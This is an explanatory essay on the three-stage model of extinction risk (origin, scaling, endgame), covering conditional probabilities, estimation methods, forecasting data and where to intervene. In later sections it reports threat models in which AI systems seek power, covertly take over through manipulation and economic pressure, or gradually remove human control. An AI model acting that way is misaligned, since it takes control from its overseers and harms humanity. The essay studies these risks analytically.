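# Three-stage models of existential risk: conditional probabilities and where to intervene

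## The three stages of a catastrophe and the chance of passing each

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out early or permanently lose most of what its future could have held. Researchers usually have in mind asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Extinction is the most obvious bad outcome, but *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) lists others that analysts fear about as much: a nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation, a permanent worldwide totalitarian regime, or climate change so severe that the Earth supports far fewer people from then on. Greaves adds that only premature extinction counts, because the heat death of the universe will end humanity in any case.

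A global catastrophe is less severe than extinction. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) says the term has no single precise definition but generally means an event that does serious damage to human well-being across the world. Many such catastrophes would leave plenty of survivors. The 1918 influenza, for example, killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. To cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, in every kind of environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce.

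The three-stage model divides the path from the first harm to extinction into three parts and assigns a probability to each. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) sets out the model and applies it only to extinction, not to other existential catastrophes.

### Why most harms stop early

Cotton-Barratt explained the puzzle behind the model in a podcast interview, *Owen Cotton-Barratt on epistemic systems & layers of defence* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Societies tend to spread things that help people and restrain things that hurt them. Companies scale up production of useful gadgets, and legislators restrict products that turn out to be poisonous, such as lead paint. Extinction would be very bad for everyone alive, so the pressure to prevent it should be enormous. It also couldn't plausibly result from billions of separate accidents,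 such as everyone falling and hitting their head on the same day, so something more systematic would have to overcome that pressure. Cotton-Barratt and his two co-authors therefore asked how such a harm could start, how it could grow to affect billions of people, and how it could then reach everyone.

Koehler, who conducted the interview, suggested that the last question resembles the one before it, since in both cases more and more people are simply being harmed. Cotton-Barratt answered with the example of a disease that kills 10% of those who catch it. Even if it infected the whole world, it would kill no more than a tenth of humanity. Something lethal to everyone in cities would kill over half of the population but miss the rest, because a disaster can grow without reaching every place where people live. He allowed that the 10% disease might still contribute to extinction if it broke down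 social structures and some further disaster followed. He considered it a matter of terminology whether to call the disease itself an extinction risk or only a risk factor (a condition that weakens the defences).

The model has three stages, each with its own defence. At the *origin* stage a catastrophe starts, and *prevention* is anything that makes this less likely. At the *scaling* stage the catastrophe becomes global, at a level that might threaten the future of civilisation, and *response* is anything that makes this less likely. In the *endgame* the global catastrophe causes extinction, either by killing everyone or by making a long-term recovery impossible. The defence at this stage is *resilience*. Some resilience exists without anyone having planned it, because people live scattered over the planet, some go months without outside contact, and some have several years of stored food.

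Response and resilience have different meanings elsewhere. The United Nations' disaster office uses "response" for the emergency services and public assistance provided during a disaster and immediately after it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use it for any step that may keep a catastrophe from becoming global, including work done years beforehand, such as writing a contingency plan for an epidemic. In their paper, "resilience" usually means the ability of humanity as a whole to recover, not that of a town or a power grid. They concede that the boundaries between the layers are not sharp and that one activity may help at more than one stage.

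### Kinds of risk at each stage

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues then sort risks by how they get past each layer. At the origin stage, they ask how many people it takes to trigger the harm and what those people know and intend. The line between "few" and "many" is vague, somewhere around a hundred thousand or a million people, but they think most plausible risks fall well to one side of it, requiring either just a laboratory or military unit or the population of a major power. At the scaling stage, they look at how much damage occurs before anyone can respond and how big the later jumps are. At the endgame stage, they separate direct risks, which kill everyone, from indirect ones, which take away the ability to survive in the long run.

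| Stage | Class | How the danger gets past the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Natural | It begins outside human control, like an asteroid |
| Origin | Unseen | A few people trigger it unaware of the danger, most plausibly with a new technology |
| Origin | Accident | A few people trigger by mistake a harm they knew to be possible |
| Origin | Malicious | A few people want to do widespread damage |
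| Origin | Latent | Many people cause the harm unknowingly, because it is indirect or delayed |
| Origin | Commons | Many people know of the harm but fail to coordinate to stop it |
| Origin | Conflict | Many people harm others deliberately, usually as a means to something else |
| Scaling | Large | The damage is already global when the first chance to respond comes |
| Scaling | Leverage | The damage multiplies in a small number of big steps |
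| Scaling | Cascading | The damage grows through many moderate steps, as in an epidemic |
| Endgame | Ubiquity | It is everywhere that people are or could plausibly be |
| Endgame | Vector | People carry it with them wherever they go |
| Endgame | Agency | Someone, or some machine, deliberately tries to reach everybody |
| Endgame | Habitat | The environment can no longer easily support human life |
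| Endgame | Capability | Society permanently loses an ability that it needs in order to survive |

Every risk gets one label for each stage. One of the paper's five worked examples is an engineered virus released by terrorists. This risk is malicious in origin, it cascades from person to person, and in the endgame it is a vector risk, because carriers bring the virus to almost every place where people live. The labels suggest different remedies. To prevent an attack, governments can combat extremism and restrict access to dangerous information. Once the virus is out, it spreads exponentially, so an early response is far more effective than a late one. Carriers may never reach an isolated, self-sufficient community, which is an argument for shelters, though some researchers think that submarine crews and remote peoples already provide most of that benefit.

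Another example is a nuclear war that begins with a false alarm. An early-warning system malfunctions, and a nuclear power launches a first strike because it wrongly believes that an attack is imminent. The origin is an accident, and the war scales by leverage, since a few individuals linked to a chain of command can set off an entire arsenal. If smoke from the burning cities then darkens the sky for years and crops fail, the endgame is a habitat risk. The remedies have little in common with those for the virus: failsafe designs and operating routines at the start, measures at the few points where the damage multiplies, and ways to feed people without normal harvests at the end. A conventional war that escalates to nuclear weapons, and from which civilisation never recovers, also scales by leverage, but it is a conflict risk in origin and a capability risk in the endgame.

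An earlier paper, *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018), describes each scenario by the critical system that breaks down, the mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and the failure to prevent or mitigate it. For a major asteroid impact, these are the global food system, a spreading cloud of dust, and the lack of any technology to deflect the asteroid. This scheme is good for finding overlaps between risks. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war can all block sunlight, so a way of producing food without it would help against all of them. But the three components are not successive stages of a disaster, so they don't give a chain of probabilities. Avin and colleagues also considered any disaster that could kill a significant portion of humanity, whereas Cotton-Barratt and colleagues focused more narrowly on extinction and so could ask what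 might stop a global catastrophe from killing the survivors.

*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024), a chapter first published as an article in 2018, writes existential risk as hazard times vulnerability times exposure, a formula that looks much closer to the three-stage model. In an earthquake, the hazard is the quake, the vulnerability is a town whose buildings or institutions cannot withstand it, and the exposure is the town's location in an earthquake zone. The chapter sorts vulnerabilities into four categories: ontological (inherent in human existence, such as the need for food and air), passive (nobody built a defence), active (what people built is flawed) and intentional (someone maintains the weakness on purpose, as when an intelligence service conceals a security flaw in critical software). The multiplication is conceptual, since the chapter does not define probabilities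 for the three terms or put them in chronological order. Liu and colleagues wanted to draw attention away from spectacular hazards and towards slow weaknesses that could turn a modest shock into a collapse.

### The three probabilities and their product

In the three-stage model, by contrast, the multiplication is literal, and it rests on conditional probability. A conditional probability is the chance of one event given that another occurs. A traveller's chance of missing a connecting flight may be small on an ordinary day and very high given that the first flight lands two hours late. In symbols, the probability of B given A is

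P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A),

so long as A has some chance of happening. Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). The same step works again for a third event, and the general result is the chain rule of probability: to find the chance that several things all happen, multiply the chance of the first by the chance of the second given the first, then by the chance of the third given both, and so on.

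Now fix one risk, R, and a period. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest the time up to 2100. The *stage probabilities* are then:

- c, the probability that R causes a catastrophe by 2100;
- g, the probability that R causes a global catastrophe by 2100, given that it causes a catastrophe in that time;
- e, the probability that R causes human extinction by 2100, given that it causes a global catastrophe in that time.

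If R could strike more than once before 2100, c is the chance that it strikes at least once, and g the chance that at least one of those catastrophes becomes global. By the chain rule, the probability that R does all three things is c × g × e. But R cannot cause extinction without causing a global catastrophe, and it cannot cause a global catastrophe without causing a catastrophe. The event "all three happen" is therefore the same event as "R causes extinction", and if p is the probability of that,

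p = c·g·e.

The formula is an identity that follows from the definitions, so it holds for any risk. It does not assume that the stages are independent, as successive coin tosses are. Each stage can happen only if the earlier ones have, and g and e account for this because they are defined as probabilities given the earlier stages. The identity does not show whether a measure that lowers one factor will leave the other two unchanged.

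The identity depends on the stages being nested, and not every list of steps is. Convergence Analysis, a research group that drew on the 2020 paper for a set of causal diagrams, traced a path from the creation of a pathogen through a pandemic and the collapse of civilisation to extinction. The group noted that some catastrophes could skip a step. In its deliberately far-fetched example, a physics experiment makes the Earth uninhabitable and kills everyone without a distinct period of collapse. A product that included "civilisation collapses" as a factor would miss that path and underestimate the probability of extinction. The three-stage model avoids this because a catastrophe that kills everyone at once is also a global one, however briefly, and passes the later stages with probability 1.

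A set of invented numbers, which will serve throughout, makes the formula concrete. Suppose that for some risk c = 0.2, g = 0.1 and e = 0.5. Then

p = 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01,

or a 1% chance of extinction by 2100. It may help to picture a thousand possible versions of the century. In 800 of them the catastrophe never starts. It starts in the other 200, and in 180 of those it stays below the global level. That leaves 20 global catastrophes. Humanity survives 10 of them and dies out in the other 10.

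Leaving out the word "given" leads to a wrong answer, as the same picture shows. The unconditional chance of a global catastrophe from this risk is 20 in 1,000, or 2%, while g is 10% because it covers only the 200 cases in which a catastrophe has begun. Multiplying the three unconditional chances (20%, 2% and 1%) would give 0.004%, which is 250 times too low.

Because the factors multiply, the product is small if any one of them is very small. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore draw a conclusion they call "somewhat obvious", that the most concerning risks are those with a realistic chance of getting past all three defences. A nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst could devastate life on Earth by stripping away the ozone layer, and neither response nor resilience would offer much hope against the worst of them. But ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that such events happen in the Earth's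 vicinity only once every 250 to 500 million years. At that rate, the chance of one before 2100 is about one in three million at most, and p must be lower still. The 10% disease from the interview, by contrast, might well start and spread, but its direct chance of killing everyone is nil.

The chosen period applies to all three factors, so a global catastrophe in 2095 that leads to extinction in 2120 adds to c and g but not to e. If the deadline is strict, capability risks hardly count, because according to the paper they might take hundreds or thousands of years to end in extinction. Including them requires either a much longer period or counting a collapse as extinction from the moment it becomes irreversible.

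### Ways to measure a reduction and to combine risks

People describe a fall in a probability either as an *absolute reduction*, measured in percentage points, or as a *proportional reduction*, measured as a share of the starting value. In the running example, lowering e from 50% to 45% and lowering g from 10% to 5% are both absolute reductions of five points, but the first cuts e by a tenth and the second cuts g by half. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare the stages by proportional reduction, because halving any one factor halves p.

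The stages of a single catastrophe are *in series*, meaning that the catastrophe happens only if it passes every one. In the same way, a burglar who wants the jewels has to get over the fence, through the door and into the safe, and fails if any one of these holds. The probability of the catastrophe is therefore the product of the stages' conditional probabilities, which is never larger than the smallest of them. Adding the three stage probabilities of the running example would give 80%, which is not a meaningful probability.

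The tyres of a car, by contrast, are risks *in parallel*, because a puncture in any one of the four is enough to stop the journey. If each has a 1% chance of a puncture on a long trip, and the punctures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%, close to the 4% given by adding the four chances. Asteroids, engineered pandemics and nuclear war are also parallel risks, since any one of them might be enough for disaster. Each also has its own origin, scaling stage and endgame, so a full account of extinction risk has to multiply the chances of passing each stage within a danger before combining the results across dangers.

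## How stage probabilities are estimated and where the stages begin and end

The formula p = c·g·e holds for any risk, but its three probabilities have to be estimated without any past human extinctions to count. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of existential hazards, from asteroid impacts to AI. They scored each method for rigour, treatment of uncertainty, usefulness, and ease of use by small research groups, and every method did badly on at least one of these criteria.

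### Records, models and judgement

Historical records help most at the origin stage, because small disasters have happened often enough to count. An analyst divides the number of events by the number of years to get an annual rate. But a short record can mislead. If asteroids of a certain size have a 0.4% chance of striking in any year, a century of records has a 67% chance of containing no strike. Beard and colleagues describe a partial remedy, which is to also count near misses, such as asteroids that passed close to the Earth.

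Human history is of little use for estimating the probability of extinction in the endgame. Anyone who studies it belongs to a species that has survived so far, so they will find no past human extinctions, however large the risk was. Researchers call this selection effect the anthropic shadow.

Analysts can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event by breaking it into steps that do have precedents and multiplying their conditional probabilities. One researcher used four such steps to estimate the chance of a nuclear war growing out of something like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Others estimated the risk from experiments that make influenza more dangerous by multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that biosecurity then fails. But two teams who used this same model for the same risk reached answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million, because they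 disagreed about the inputs.

More elaborate models can represent several routes to a disaster. A fault tree starts from the failure and works backwards through "and" gates, where several things must all go wrong, and "or" gates, where any one is enough. A Bayesian network also has a table for each event, showing how its probability depends on other events. Beard and colleagues rated these networks highly for their treatment of uncertainty, but found that nobody had yet applied one directly to existential risk.

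The remaining method is judgement, which about 45% of the sources in the review relied on at least partly, including every source on AI. Beard and colleagues would like to see more structured methods, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's reasons and then answer again.

### From a biological attack to extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) used all three kinds of evidence in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* to make an early estimate of the risk from biological weapons. They offered their figures as rough guesses for comparing orders of magnitude. Their calculation for attacks by terrorists and criminals follows the three stages closely.

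It begins with a count. Records list 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015 and 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, or about one a year of each, and the calculation assumes one attack a year. The next step uses a power law, a pattern in which the chance of an event falls by a constant ratio each time its size grows tenfold. Earlier research on chemical and biological terrorism had found that ratio to be about three, which makes the chance that an attack kills more than x people roughly x^(−0.5). For five billion deaths this is 0.000014. Finally, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that 10% of attacks on that scale would eventually lead to extinction, for example because society breaks down. The result is

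1 attack a year × 0.000014 × 0.1 = 0.0000014,

or 1.4 in a million each year, which comes to 0.014% over a century.

The evidence is weaker for each successive number. The first comes from a list of real incidents, the second is extrapolated from a pattern in small attacks to billions of deaths, and the third is an assumption. The list includes hoaxes and attacks that hurt nobody, and only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents killed anyone, but the power law describes only lethal attacks, so the product probably overstates the risk at past levels of technology. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie thought the main future danger would come from technology that makes advanced weapons much easier to build, and historical data don't account for that.

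Their calculation for war has one more step. A new war breaks out about every two years, 0.01% of wars kill more than five billion people, bioweapons are responsible in 10% of those cases, and 10% of those end in extinction. Multiplying these figures gives an extinction probability of 5 in ten million a year.

A third calculation concerns research on dangerous pathogens. An earlier risk assessment had estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance that an accident in an American laboratory would start a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States. They gave each pandemic a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, a figure they called "somewhat arbitrary". The resulting annual risk of existential catastrophe is between 1.6 in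 a hundred million and 8 in ten million.

A stage's probability depends on where the stage begins, so the last factor can be 10% in the first calculation and 0.01% in the third without contradiction. The 10% applies after five billion people have died, while the 0.01% applies after any global pandemic from this research. The risk assessment's estimate for an escaped wild-type influenza virus was between 4 million and 80 million deaths.

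The power law can show how the stage probabilities change when the boundaries between stages move. The table covers a century of attacks at the assumed rate, under the assumption that only attacks that kill at least five billion people can lead to extinction.

| A catastrophe starts with | It becomes global at | c | g | e | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any attack | 5 billion deaths | about 100% | 0.14% | 10% | 0.014% |
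| An attack that kills 100,000 | 5 billion deaths | 27% | 0.52% | 10% | 0.014% |
| An attack that kills 100,000 | 500 million deaths | 27% | 1.7% | 3.2% | 0.014% |

The risk is the same in every row because moving a boundary only shifts probability from one factor to its neighbour. The size of any one factor therefore depends partly on where the analyst drew the boundaries.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie also cited a survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100. That is more than a hundred times the figure from the power law. They considered the survey answers subjective and unreliable, but the survey was their only method that estimated the chance of extinction directly.

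### Endgame probabilities implied by forecasts

If a forecaster gives one probability for a global catastrophe and another for extinction, the endgame probability follows by division. Extinction includes a global catastrophe, so

e = P(extinction) / P(global catastrophe).

The largest set of such pairs comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It included 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. Rose Hadshar and the institute published the median forecasts for individual risks, and *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the experts' totals for all causes. The last column gives the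 result of the division.

| Forecasters and risk, by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction | Implied e |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts on AI | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Superforecasters on AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Superforecasters on nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Superforecasters on engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Superforecasters on natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Superforecasters on all causes | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |
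| Experts on all causes | 20% | 6% | 30% |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that extinction from AI was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. The reversal comes entirely from the endgame, the stage between catastrophe and extinction. Several teams doubted that an AI system would devote resources to killing millions of people in remote places. Others replied that such a system might invent new ways to do it and would only have to succeed once.

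The same division shows that the two groups disagreed about AI mainly over whether it would cause a catastrophe. The experts' probability of catastrophe was almost six times the superforecasters', but the implied endgame probabilities were fairly close, at 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

These are ratios of medians, which can differ from the median of the forecasters' own ratios because the median forecaster on one question may be a different person from the median forecaster on the other. Suppose three people give catastrophe probabilities of 1%, 10% and 20%, and extinction probabilities of 0.5%, 1% and 0.4%, respectively. The medians are 10% and 0.5%, which imply an e of 5%. But the three people's own endgame probabilities are 50%, 10% and 2%, with a median of 10%. Beard and colleagues warn that the same problem arises when medians are multiplied. A survey's median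 chance of superintelligence times its median chance of extinction given superintelligence may differ substantially from the group's median forecast of extinction by that route.

The ratios also depend on the deadline. For AI, the superforecasters' medians imply an e of 1% by 2030, 4% by 2050 and 18% by 2100. The cut-off may explain part of the rise, and forecasters may also have expected later AI systems to be more dangerous. The division also assumes that every extinction involves a catastrophe as the tournament defined it. That would be false if the population dwindled to below 5,000 without a tenth of it dying in any five-year period.

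Four months of discussion didn't settle which group to believe. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups' answers on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the groups about equally accurate overall. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, it is still not known whether skill at such questions carries over even to forecasts five to eight years ahead.

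All these forecasts date from before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports newer ones from a survey in May and June 2026, which used the same threshold of 10% of humanity dying within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI causes such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and a 10% chance if progress is rapid. With rapid progress, the median for a catastrophe from any cause was 15%. The institute calculated AI's share of the total for each respondent before taking the median, which avoids the problem with ratios of medians. But it published no matching figures for extinction, so the survey updates the chance of reaching a global catastrophe but not the 2022 estimate of e.

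### From collapse to extinction

A global catastrophe might leave many survivors but no functioning civilisation. In an interview with Koehler and colleagues, Cotton-Barratt considered how likely humanity would then be to die out, excluding cases where someone or something hunts down the survivors. He thought several years of work with a good research team could plausibly lead him to an estimate above 10%, and about as plausibly to one below 0.1%.

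Part of Cotton-Barratt's uncertainty was about whether survivors could rebuild technology. Earlier generations have burnt much of the easily available fossil fuel, which might make a second industrial revolution harder. But survivors would find large amounts of refined metal in the ruins, and Koehler added that they would still have books. Cotton-Barratt was moderately optimistic that they could rebuild if the environment wasn't too damaged. If smoke or dust kept blocking the sun, the survivors might dwindle over hundreds or thousands of years.

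He was less sure about politics but guessed that it mattered most. Recovery might depend on whether people trusted one another and could hold the powerful to account. Even the direction of the effect is hard to predict, because a nuclear war might leave everyone hostile or might convince the survivors that they had to cooperate.

Raising e from 0.1% to 10% increases the product a hundredfold. In the running example, where c is 20% and g is 10%, the total risk is 0.002% if e is 0.1% and 0.2% if e is 10%. Someone who thinks these two values equally likely should use their average, about 5%. Nearly all of that average comes from the high value, so evidence against the high value would lower the estimate far more than further evidence for the low one.

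*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) clarifies what such an estimate has to cover. It defines recovery from an AI catastrophe as avoiding extinction as well as any permanent loss of the capacity for civilisation or of human influence over the future. A recovered society wouldn't need today's institutions or technology. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that a society that hasn't recovered by some chosen date may still recover later. They give no probabilities, so their work doesn't narrow the hundredfold range.

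### The multiple stage fallacy

Some analysts use more than three stages, in the hope that smaller steps will be easier to judge. A well-known example is Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which deals with AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand their strategic situation. Hadshar lists his first four steps, each conditional on the ones before it, with 2070 as the deadline:

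1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80%.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways with a high impact, such as a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.

The product is about 14%. Two further steps, that these systems permanently disempower humanity and that this is an existential catastrophe, bring the total down to 5%, so together they must have a probability of about 37%. Carlsmith has since raised his total to more than 10%.

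Long chains of this kind can produce totals that are too low, an error that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the *multiple stage fallacy*. People are reluctant to give a probability close to 100%, even when a step is almost certain. Someone who would answer 50% to a single question might cautiously answer 70% to each of its four parts, and the product would be 24%. With eight parts it would be 6%, even though the person has learned nothing new.

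Another cause is failing to fully account for the condition in a conditional probability. To judge Carlsmith's fourth step, a forecaster has to imagine a future in which the first three have already come true. In some such futures, developers have well-behaved AI systems that they can use for defence. In others, early accidents have led to strict rules, or a dangerous system appears without warning. It is much easier to judge the fourth step as if it would happen under present conditions. A chain can also miss a route to the outcome, as in the earlier example of the physics experiment.

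Defenders of staged arguments can reply that the multiplication is valid. If the total is too low, at least one conditional probability is too low or a route is missing, and a critic should be able to say which. The same reluctance to assign probabilities near 100% can also make the danger look too great. Suppose an argument lists six things that must all go right for humanity to survive and gives each an 80% chance. Multiplying these gives a 26% chance of survival, which is too low if the individual chances should have been closer to 100%.

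This reply is right about the logic, but the fallacy is about how people choose the numbers, and multiplying them correctly doesn't prevent bad estimates. One check is to estimate the same risk with fewer steps. Carlsmith's six could become three: whether anyone builds such systems, whether they turn out to seek power, and whether they then take over. If the shorter chain gives a much higher answer, at least one of the two sets of estimates must be wrong.

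### Why averages of the stages can mislead

Even with three stages, multiplying the average value of each factor can give the wrong total. Suppose an analyst considers the modern world equally likely to be fragile or robust. Catastrophes spread easily and survivors struggle in a fragile world, but not in a robust one.

| | g | e | g × e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile world | 18% | 90% | 16.2% |
| Robust world | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
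| Average | 10% | 50% | 8.2% |

The averages of g and e are the values from the running example, and multiplying them gives 5%. But the average of the products is 8.2%. With c at 20%, the true risk is 1.64%, not 1%. The general rule, in which E stands for the average, is

E[g·e] = E[g] × E[e] + cov(g, e).

The last term, the covariance, is positive when g and e tend to be high together, negative when one tends to be high while the other is low, and zero when they are unrelated. Here it is 3.2 percentage points. If the analyst instead thought the risks that spread most easily were the least deadly, and so paired 18% with 10% and 2% with 90%, the total risk would be 0.36%.

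The identity p = c·g·e still holds in all these cases. The mistake is to use 50% for e. A global catastrophe is nine times as likely in the fragile world, so once one has happened, the analyst should be 90% sure that the world is fragile. The chance of extinction given a global catastrophe is then 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%, and the correct value of p is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.82 = 1.64%. Reaching a late stage is evidence about how dangerous the world is, which is easy to forget when estimating the stages one at a time.

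A different problem is that medians can understate the risk when the stage probabilities are uncertain. If three independent factors are each known to be 50%, their product is 12.5%. If each is instead equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the average product is still 12.5%, but the median falls to 4.5%. Someone who looked only at the median would conclude that the risk had fallen, when only the uncertainty had grown. The average is the right figure for the probability of a disaster and for any decision based on expected losses.

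### Losing control without a catastrophe

Some possible disasters have no obvious middle stage. Carlsmith's example of a high impact, a trillion dollars of damage, fits an AI system that attacks infrastructure or fights openly for control. It fits less well if people gradually hand power to a seemingly trustworthy system that acquires resources legally. A covert takeover through manipulation and economic pressure might also cause little measurable damage until it was complete. It is also unclear whether money spent on defence would count towards the trillion. Forecasters who take the threshold literally will leave out gradual or covert paths, so their numbers for the fourth step could differ from those of forecasters who read it loosely, even if they all agree about the danger.

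A gradual loss of human control, with no single decisive event, is an even harder case. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Leading AI companies typically test their models for abilities relevant to the sudden kind. Chin added the gradual kind to his list because it combines different features and because more people now consider it a credible threat.

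Sienicki and Sienicki describe how it might happen. People delegate important decisions to AI systems, institutions come to depend on them, and eventually no realistic way remains to take the decisions back. Delegation alone isn't enough, since people may keep the right and the practical ability to reverse it. But if they lose both for good, humanity has permanently lost its influence over the future, possibly while remaining prosperous and in good health. To allow for this, Sienicki and Sienicki add a second term to the probability. If C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI and E is any of their three permanent outcomes, then

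P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(E and not C).

The first term corresponds to the three-stage product, with origin and scaling combined in P(C). The second covers every path that reaches a permanent outcome without the catastrophe. They don't estimate either term. In an invented example, if P(C) is 2% and P(E | C) is 50%, the first term is 1%. If there is also a 0.5% chance of a gradual and permanent loss of control, the total is 1.5%, and the product alone would miss a third of it.

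The original model doesn't need the second term for extinction, because its stages are nested. The term is needed when the outcome can leave people alive. An analyst could avoid the term by counting the loss of control itself as a global catastrophe from the moment it becomes irreversible. But e would then be 100% on that path by definition, and anything people could still do to prevent the outcome would belong to the two earlier stages.

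## Why the highest stage probability is not a guide to where to act

One way to choose where to act is to put the next unit of money or effort into the stage with the highest probability. This rule has no established name, but it can be called the *largest-risk heuristic*. In the running example, the stage probabilities are 20% for the origin (c), 10% for scaling (g) and 50% for the endgame (e), so a foundation that followed the heuristic and had money for one project would choose the endgame.

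The rule concerns the stages of a single danger. Choosing between separate dangers is another matter, and there size does count.

### The case for the rule

Acting at the stage with the highest probability has an obvious appeal. A stage at 50% can fall by more percentage points than a stage at 10%, so reducing it seems to offer a larger gain. A high probability also means that the defence at that stage is weak, and people usually fix the weakest part first.

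A better reason is neglect. In the podcast interview with Cotton-Barratt, recorded in February 2020 and published that December, Koehler pointed out that the world suffers few medium-sized or large disasters, so the early defences must be fairly strong. There is much less evidence that the later ones are, which might be a reason to work on them. Her example was David Denkenberger's research on ways to feed people after a disaster that blocks out the sun.

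Cotton-Barratt broadly agreed. He said that people attend to the kinds of disaster they have seen, and that they have little experience of stopping very large ones. Anyone who develops a protection for the whole world also captures only a small part of the benefit, so markets will probably supply too little protection. If so, a high endgame probability may partly reflect how little anyone has done to lower it, and the first serious attempt might achieve a lot.

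### How Koehler and Cotton-Barratt came to reject it

Cotton-Barratt used an example about AI to reject the idea that the stage with the highest probability is the best place to act. He described what he called a cartoon version of the risk, in which a single AI system gains a large share of the world's power and has no use for humans. By the endgame, the system would be deliberately trying to cause extinction, and he doubted that people could do much about it then. He would focus on preventing the problem or keeping it small.

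Koehler pointed out that even if the last stage has the highest probability, people shouldn't necessarily focus on it, because reducing its probability by a given proportion may be harder than doing the same for an earlier stage. Cotton-Barratt agreed, and added that a stage with a very high probability might not be worth any investment.

Koehler objected to that addition because she didn't see why a large probability should be hard to halve. It might be large because nobody is working on it, in which case any work at all might halve it. Cotton-Barratt replied that he had been relying on several assumptions and wasn't very confident about how closely they would hold.

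Her objection is a good one, but it is about how difficult the probabilities are to reduce. The case against the largest-risk heuristic needs only the fact that halving any of the three stage probabilities halves the total risk, which is true however hard large probabilities are to halve.

### The argument from halving

The arithmetic rests on three premises:

1. The danger causes extinction only if it passes every stage, so p = c·g·e.
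2. The aim is to make p as low as possible.
3. The measure under consideration lowers one stage probability and leaves the other two unchanged.

Suppose a measure multiplies one stage probability by some fraction k. If it acts on the origin, the total risk becomes (k·c)·g·e, which is k·p. The result is the same if it acts on scaling or the endgame, so halving any stage's probability halves the risk of extinction. This is true whatever the stage's initial probability, so that probability can't be a reason for choosing the stage.

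The same is true in the running example's thousand possible centuries, which contain 200 catastrophes, 20 global catastrophes and 10 extinctions. Halving c leaves 100 catastrophes, of which 10 become global and 5 end in extinction. Halving g leaves all 200 catastrophes, but only 10 become global and 5 end in extinction. Halving e leaves all 20 global catastrophes, but only 5 end in extinction. In each case p falls from 1% to 0.5%.

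Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which of the three probabilities people can halve the most times. Three halvings leave an eighth of the original risk, or 0.125% in the example, whether all three are at one stage or one is at each.

The equation p = c·g·e follows from the model's definitions, but the other premises are open to challenge. Someone may want to prevent catastrophes that kill millions without ending humanity, as well as to lower p. Some measures also affect several stages at once. Neither complication supports the largest-risk heuristic, because neither makes the stage with the highest probability especially important.

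The argument also shows why the weakest defence isn't necessarily the one to strengthen first. Defences in series protect people if any one of them holds, whereas a boat can sink because of a single rotten plank. If a household has a flimsy fence and a decent safe, it can halve its chance of losing the jewels by halving either the chance that a burglar gets over the fence or the chance that one who does then opens the safe, so the fence's weakness doesn't determine which to improve.

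### Equal cuts in percentage points

The heuristic does even worse if we take the same number of percentage points off each stage instead of halving each probability. A defender of the heuristic might think this comparison fairer, because halving removes 25 points from the endgame probability but only five from the scaling probability.

| Stage | Starting value | p if the stage is halved | Value after a five-point cut | p after a five-point cut |
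|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin (c) | 20% | 0.5% | 15% | 0.75% |
| Scaling (g) | 10% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Endgame (e) | 50% | 0.5% | 45% | 0.9% |

Cutting the probability of the scaling stage by five percentage points lowers the total risk by half a point, while the same cut to the endgame lowers it by only a tenth of a point. Choosing the stage with the highest probability therefore means choosing the endgame, where the cut reduces total risk the least.

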